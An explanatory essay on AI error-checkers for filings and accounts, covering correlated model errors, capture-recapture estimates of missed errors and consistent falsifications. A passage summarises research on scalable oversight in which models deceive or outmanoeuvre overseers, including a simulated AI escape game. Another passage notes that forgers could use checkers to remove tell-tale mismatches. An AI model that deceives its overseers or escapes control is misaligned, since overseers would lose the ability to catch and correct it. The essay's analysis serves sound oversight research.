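A checker that approves entries can mislead people more than one that only lists problems. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of facts taken from research sources and asked a model to check it against those sources. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also approved all 40 cells whose contents the researchers had moved to the wrong row or column, and gave page numbers for them. Newer models would probably miss fewer of these errors, but a page number is little evidence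 that an approved entry is correct unless someone checks the page.

### A second check on 100 errors

One natural response is to have someone else check again. Suppose a batch of draft filings contains 100 errors, and the companies run a checker that finds 76% of them, the same share GPT-5.5 found on FIND. The companies correct those 76 before filing, and the other 24 reach the regulator.

If the regulator uses the same model, it will find few of the 24 errors, because the model has just missed them, though it may find some because a model's answers vary between runs. With very few correct flags, the regulator may conclude that the filings are nearly free of errors. An independent checker with the same recall would find 76 percent of the 24, or about 18, and leave 6.

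Two checkers are independent in this sense if an error that one misses is no harder than average for the other to find. If they miss the same errors more often than expected by chance, their errors are correlated. A correlation of 0 means their misses overlap no more than expected by chance, and for checkers with equal recall, a correlation of 1 means they miss exactly the same errors. In this example, the second checker finds about 18 × (1 − correlation) of the remaining errors.

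| Correlation between the two checkers' misses | Found by the second checker, out of 24 | Still in the filings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 6 |
| 0.39 | 11 | 13 |
| 0.56 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 | 0 | 24 |

The two middle values are average correlations from recent studies of language models. Those studies used short questions instead of filings, so the table shows how much correlation could matter but doesn't predict what a regulator would find.

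### How similar models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices among the wrong options. On another set, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 12.7 percent for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

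This measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often both are wrong. For document checkers, that frequency is what matters, because two checkers that both fail to flag an error have automatically given the same wrong answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA that adjusts for accuracy. The adjustment is necessary because two very accurate models will agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. The formula is:

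CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of four-option questions correctly and give the same answer on 90 percent of the questions. By chance, both would be right on 81 percent and would choose the same wrong option on about 0.3 percent, so they would agree on about 81.3 percent. CAPA divides their agreement above chance (90 − 81.3 = 8.7 points) by the maximum possible (100 − 81.3 = 18.7 points), which gives about 0.46. The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option.

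Across 130 models, CAPA rose with accuracy, even though Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers. They also had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51 percent on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 percent. An office that checks AI-drafted bills with a model similar to the one that drafted them risks the same bias.

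Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often models err on the same items, using a task close to finding contradictions. Nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. At that correlation, nine votes carry about as much information as two independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2).

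All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. They all gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. On the items that every model got wrong, about half of the errors came from seeing a contradiction where most people did not, so several models can also agree on a false alarm. In FinVerBench, seven models gave identical verdicts because they flagged every statement. Some of the errors in Kohli's test may be matters of opinion, though, because people also disagreed about many of the sentences.

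Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are more alike. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models from three companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which of two responses was better. The models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent models would have been.

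A pair of strong models can still leave fewer errors than a pair of weaker ones. At 92 percent accuracy and an error correlation of 0.56, two models would both be wrong on about 5 percent of items. The five weaker models that Hossain and colleagues tested in the same way averaged 66 percent accuracy with a correlation of 0.20, so two of them would both be wrong on about 16 percent. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a theoretical paper, assumes that as AI improves, mistakes unique to one model disappear faster than shared ones. If so, total errors can fall even as a second model finds a smaller share of those that remain.

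*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These correlations are less alarming than they look, because all forecasters face the same surprises. If two forecasters gave every event a 50 percent chance, their errors would match exactly, even if they had reached that figure in different ways.

### When a different model helps

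The evidence closest to document checking comes from errors in papers and similar work, where a second model often helps. GPT-5.5 found 71 of the 100 errors that Litvak planted in psychology papers. All the versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini together found 91, including 20 of the 29 that GPT-5.5 had missed, and adding two commercial checkers brought the total to 93. Pooling the results would also have pooled the false alarms, which Litvak did not count.

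Zubeldia and colleagues compared which planted errors different AI reviewers found in astrophysics papers. Agreement between any two reviewers was moderate at most, with a maximum kappa of 0.49. Nguyen and colleagues found that all three models they compared flagged 31.6 percent of the paragraphs that at least one of them flagged. Human reviewers differed more, and mostly commented on different paragraphs from the AI systems. Experts may also differ more from each other than models do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models and experts both assessed cancer research. The models tended to name the same limitations as one another, while the experts generally named different ones.

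*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared a second review by the same model with a second review by a different one. Two reviews by the same model found 64 of 150 known errors. One review by each of two models found 85, a gain of 14 percentage points. Both models found 35 of those 85 errors, so their separate totals add up to 120. Independent checkers with those totals would have found at least 96 errors between them, rather than 85.

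### Estimating what two checkers missed

The overlap between two lists of errors can also be used to estimate how many errors neither checker found. Suppose one checker finds 40 errors in a batch of documents and another finds 30, with 24 in common. The second checker found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60 percent. If it is equally good at finding all the other errors, its 30 finds are 60 percent of the total, which must be 50:

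40 × 30 / 24 = 50

Together the checkers found 40 + 30 − 24, or 46, different errors, so the estimate implies that 4 remain.

Petersen devised this method in 1896 to estimate the number of fish migrating into a Danish fjord, according to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012). Software engineers later applied it to bugs, treating each inspector's list as a catch. The method requires a record of which errors each checker found, because the overlap can't be calculated from the totals of 40 and 30 alone. A common refinement, the Chapman estimate, adds one to each count before the calculation and subtracts one afterwards, which gives 49.8 here. Webster and Kemp showed that the usual estimates are often too small even when the searches are independent.

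The estimate can be far too low when both checkers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose the documents contain 100 errors, of which 50 are fairly easy to find and 50 are invisible to both checkers, perhaps because they involve long sums that neither model tries. The first checker finds 80 percent of the easy errors, or 40, and the second finds 60 percent, or 30. If they search the easy errors independently, they will have 24 in common (80 percent of 60 percent of 50). These are the same three numbers as before, so the formula again gives 50. That is the correct number of easy errors, but it leaves out the 50 that neither checker could find, so 54 errors remain instead of 4.

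The review experiment shows the same bias in a case where the errors were known. The two models' totals add up to 120, so their product can't be more than 60 × 60. Both models found 35 of the same errors, so the formula gives at most 103, but the researchers knew of 150.

False flags make the estimate too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) compares them to "ghost" animals in ecology, which appear when a faulty genetic test makes one animal look like two. A ghost adds to one list but never to the overlap. If 5 of the first checker's 40 flags were false and the second checker didn't repeat them, the estimate should be 35 × 30 / 24, or about 44, instead of 50. Someone therefore has to confirm the flags before using the formula. Even then, the result is probably an underestimate, because two language models are likely to miss some of the same errors.

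### False numbers that agree

All of these calculations concern errors that a reader could in principle find in the document. A false number that agrees with everything around it will not appear on either checker's list unless someone looks outside the document.

Suppose a company invents a credit sale of $10 million. Ignoring tax and costs, its revenue, profit, retained earnings and money owed by customers all rise by $10 million. The cash flow statement starts from the higher profit and subtracts the unpaid bill, so cash doesn't change. The balance sheet still balances, and every identity in Panda's list still holds. A checker would pass these accounts and flag those of an honest company that had mistyped one digit. Kensho describes consistency as a necessary condition, which means a correct document has to be consistent, but a consistent document may still be false.

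A check can even turn a visible error into a hidden one. An official can clear the flag on the school district's table by raising the total or by cutting the high school figure to 1,456. If the register lists 1,509, the second change leaves two wrong numbers instead of one, and a reader can't detect either from the page alone. An agency that judged its staff by how few flags their documents raised would encourage this kind of change.

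People who forge documents can use a checker in the same way. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026) tested lending staff on forged tax forms and bank statements whose identifying details didn't match. The researchers deliberately left these mismatches in to give the staff a chance to notice them. A forger could have a model find and remove such mismatches before applying for a loan. The study did not test fully consistent forgeries.

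Oversight is generally harder when the other side is trying to hide something and is more capable than the overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which one model tried to deceive or outmanoeuvre another. They rated the models with Elo scores, as in chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage should win ten games out of eleven. From the results, they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer in general ability:

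| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate before a judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game with a hidden traitor | 13.5% |
| Finding a flaw hidden in computer code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI's escape in a simulation | 9.4% |

These estimates allow for a chain of intermediate models, each checking a slightly stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so extra steps don't always help. Success rates fell further for stronger systems.

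The code game most resembles doctored accounts, because the hidden flaw has to get past automatic tests as well as the overseer. But stronger models won more often mainly because more of their flawed programs worked, not because the flaws in those programs were harder to spot. The models are also old, and most errors in official documents are accidents, so the 10 percent figure is not a forecast for filings. GPT-5.5's score of 76 percent on FIND may not hold for errors that someone has hidden on purpose.

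### Looking for the errors that remain

Planted errors, random audits, different methods and outside records can each reveal some of the errors a checker misses. Suppose the 24 errors that reached the regulator are in 24 separate filings out of 1,000.

Planting test errors in copies of filings measures a checker's recall and shows whether two checkers miss the same errors, though it finds none of the 24 errors. If each checker misses 24 of 100 planted errors and both miss 16, their misses have a correlation of 0.56, and the regulator should try another pair. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify shared mistakes. Lovering and colleagues needed two hours to plant each error, so a set of 100 would take about 200 hours. Recall on planted errors can also overstate recall on real ones. GPT-5's recall fell from 64 percent on planted errors to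 7 percent on errors that analysts had found in real reports.

In the same 200 hours, a person could check the tables in 50 filings picked at random. This can reveal natural errors that every model misses, but the sample would contain only about one of the 24, and there is a 30 percent chance it would contain none. Even if a perfect auditor found nothing in the sample, the true share of faulty filings could plausibly be nearly 6 percent. Random audits therefore work better on rough drafts, where errors are common, than on finished filings.

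*A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* (2016) points out another weakness. People who find 10 new errors in a sample of 1,000 records can expect 10,000 in a million only if they found every error in the sample. The analysts in the FIND research, for example, missed errors that GPT-5 found. A second auditor who works without seeing the first auditor's list or the model's would help show how much the first missed.

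Adding a different method of checking may help more than adding a different company's model. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 in one test, but did not reduce the cases where both are wrong and nothing is flagged. A fixed rule has different weaknesses from a model, and it will catch every wrong sum it covers, including one in a 60-row table that two models have skipped.

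A second model can also use a different method from the first. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), models from different families each solved a problem without seeing the proposed solutions, and their most common answer decided which solution to accept. On a mathematics competition, this was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than methods that relied on a single model. A document checker could similarly have the second model calculate each total from its rows before seeing the printed total.

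A different method can also add errors if it is weak and can override the others. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) combined language models with a smaller model trained to judge whether a text supports a claim. When the two disagreed, the language model was right 76 to 78 percent of the time and the smaller model 12 to 14 percent. A cautious rule for combining their verdicts fixed 11 mistakes by Qwen3, one of the language models, but overrode 133 of its correct answers. Sending the disagreements to a person would have been better.

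None of these methods would find the invented sale unless someone looked beyond the accounts. *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) shows why more discussion between models cannot replace that outside check. In its experiment, the true value of a record was set at random, and a model received three earlier reports that might be wrong. The model could make the reports agree without seeing the record, but if they had lost the true value, it had to read the record to recover it.

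The record also has to come from someone other than the person who may have falsified it. The company's own ledger would show the same $10 million sale, but the supposed customer could say it never bought anything.
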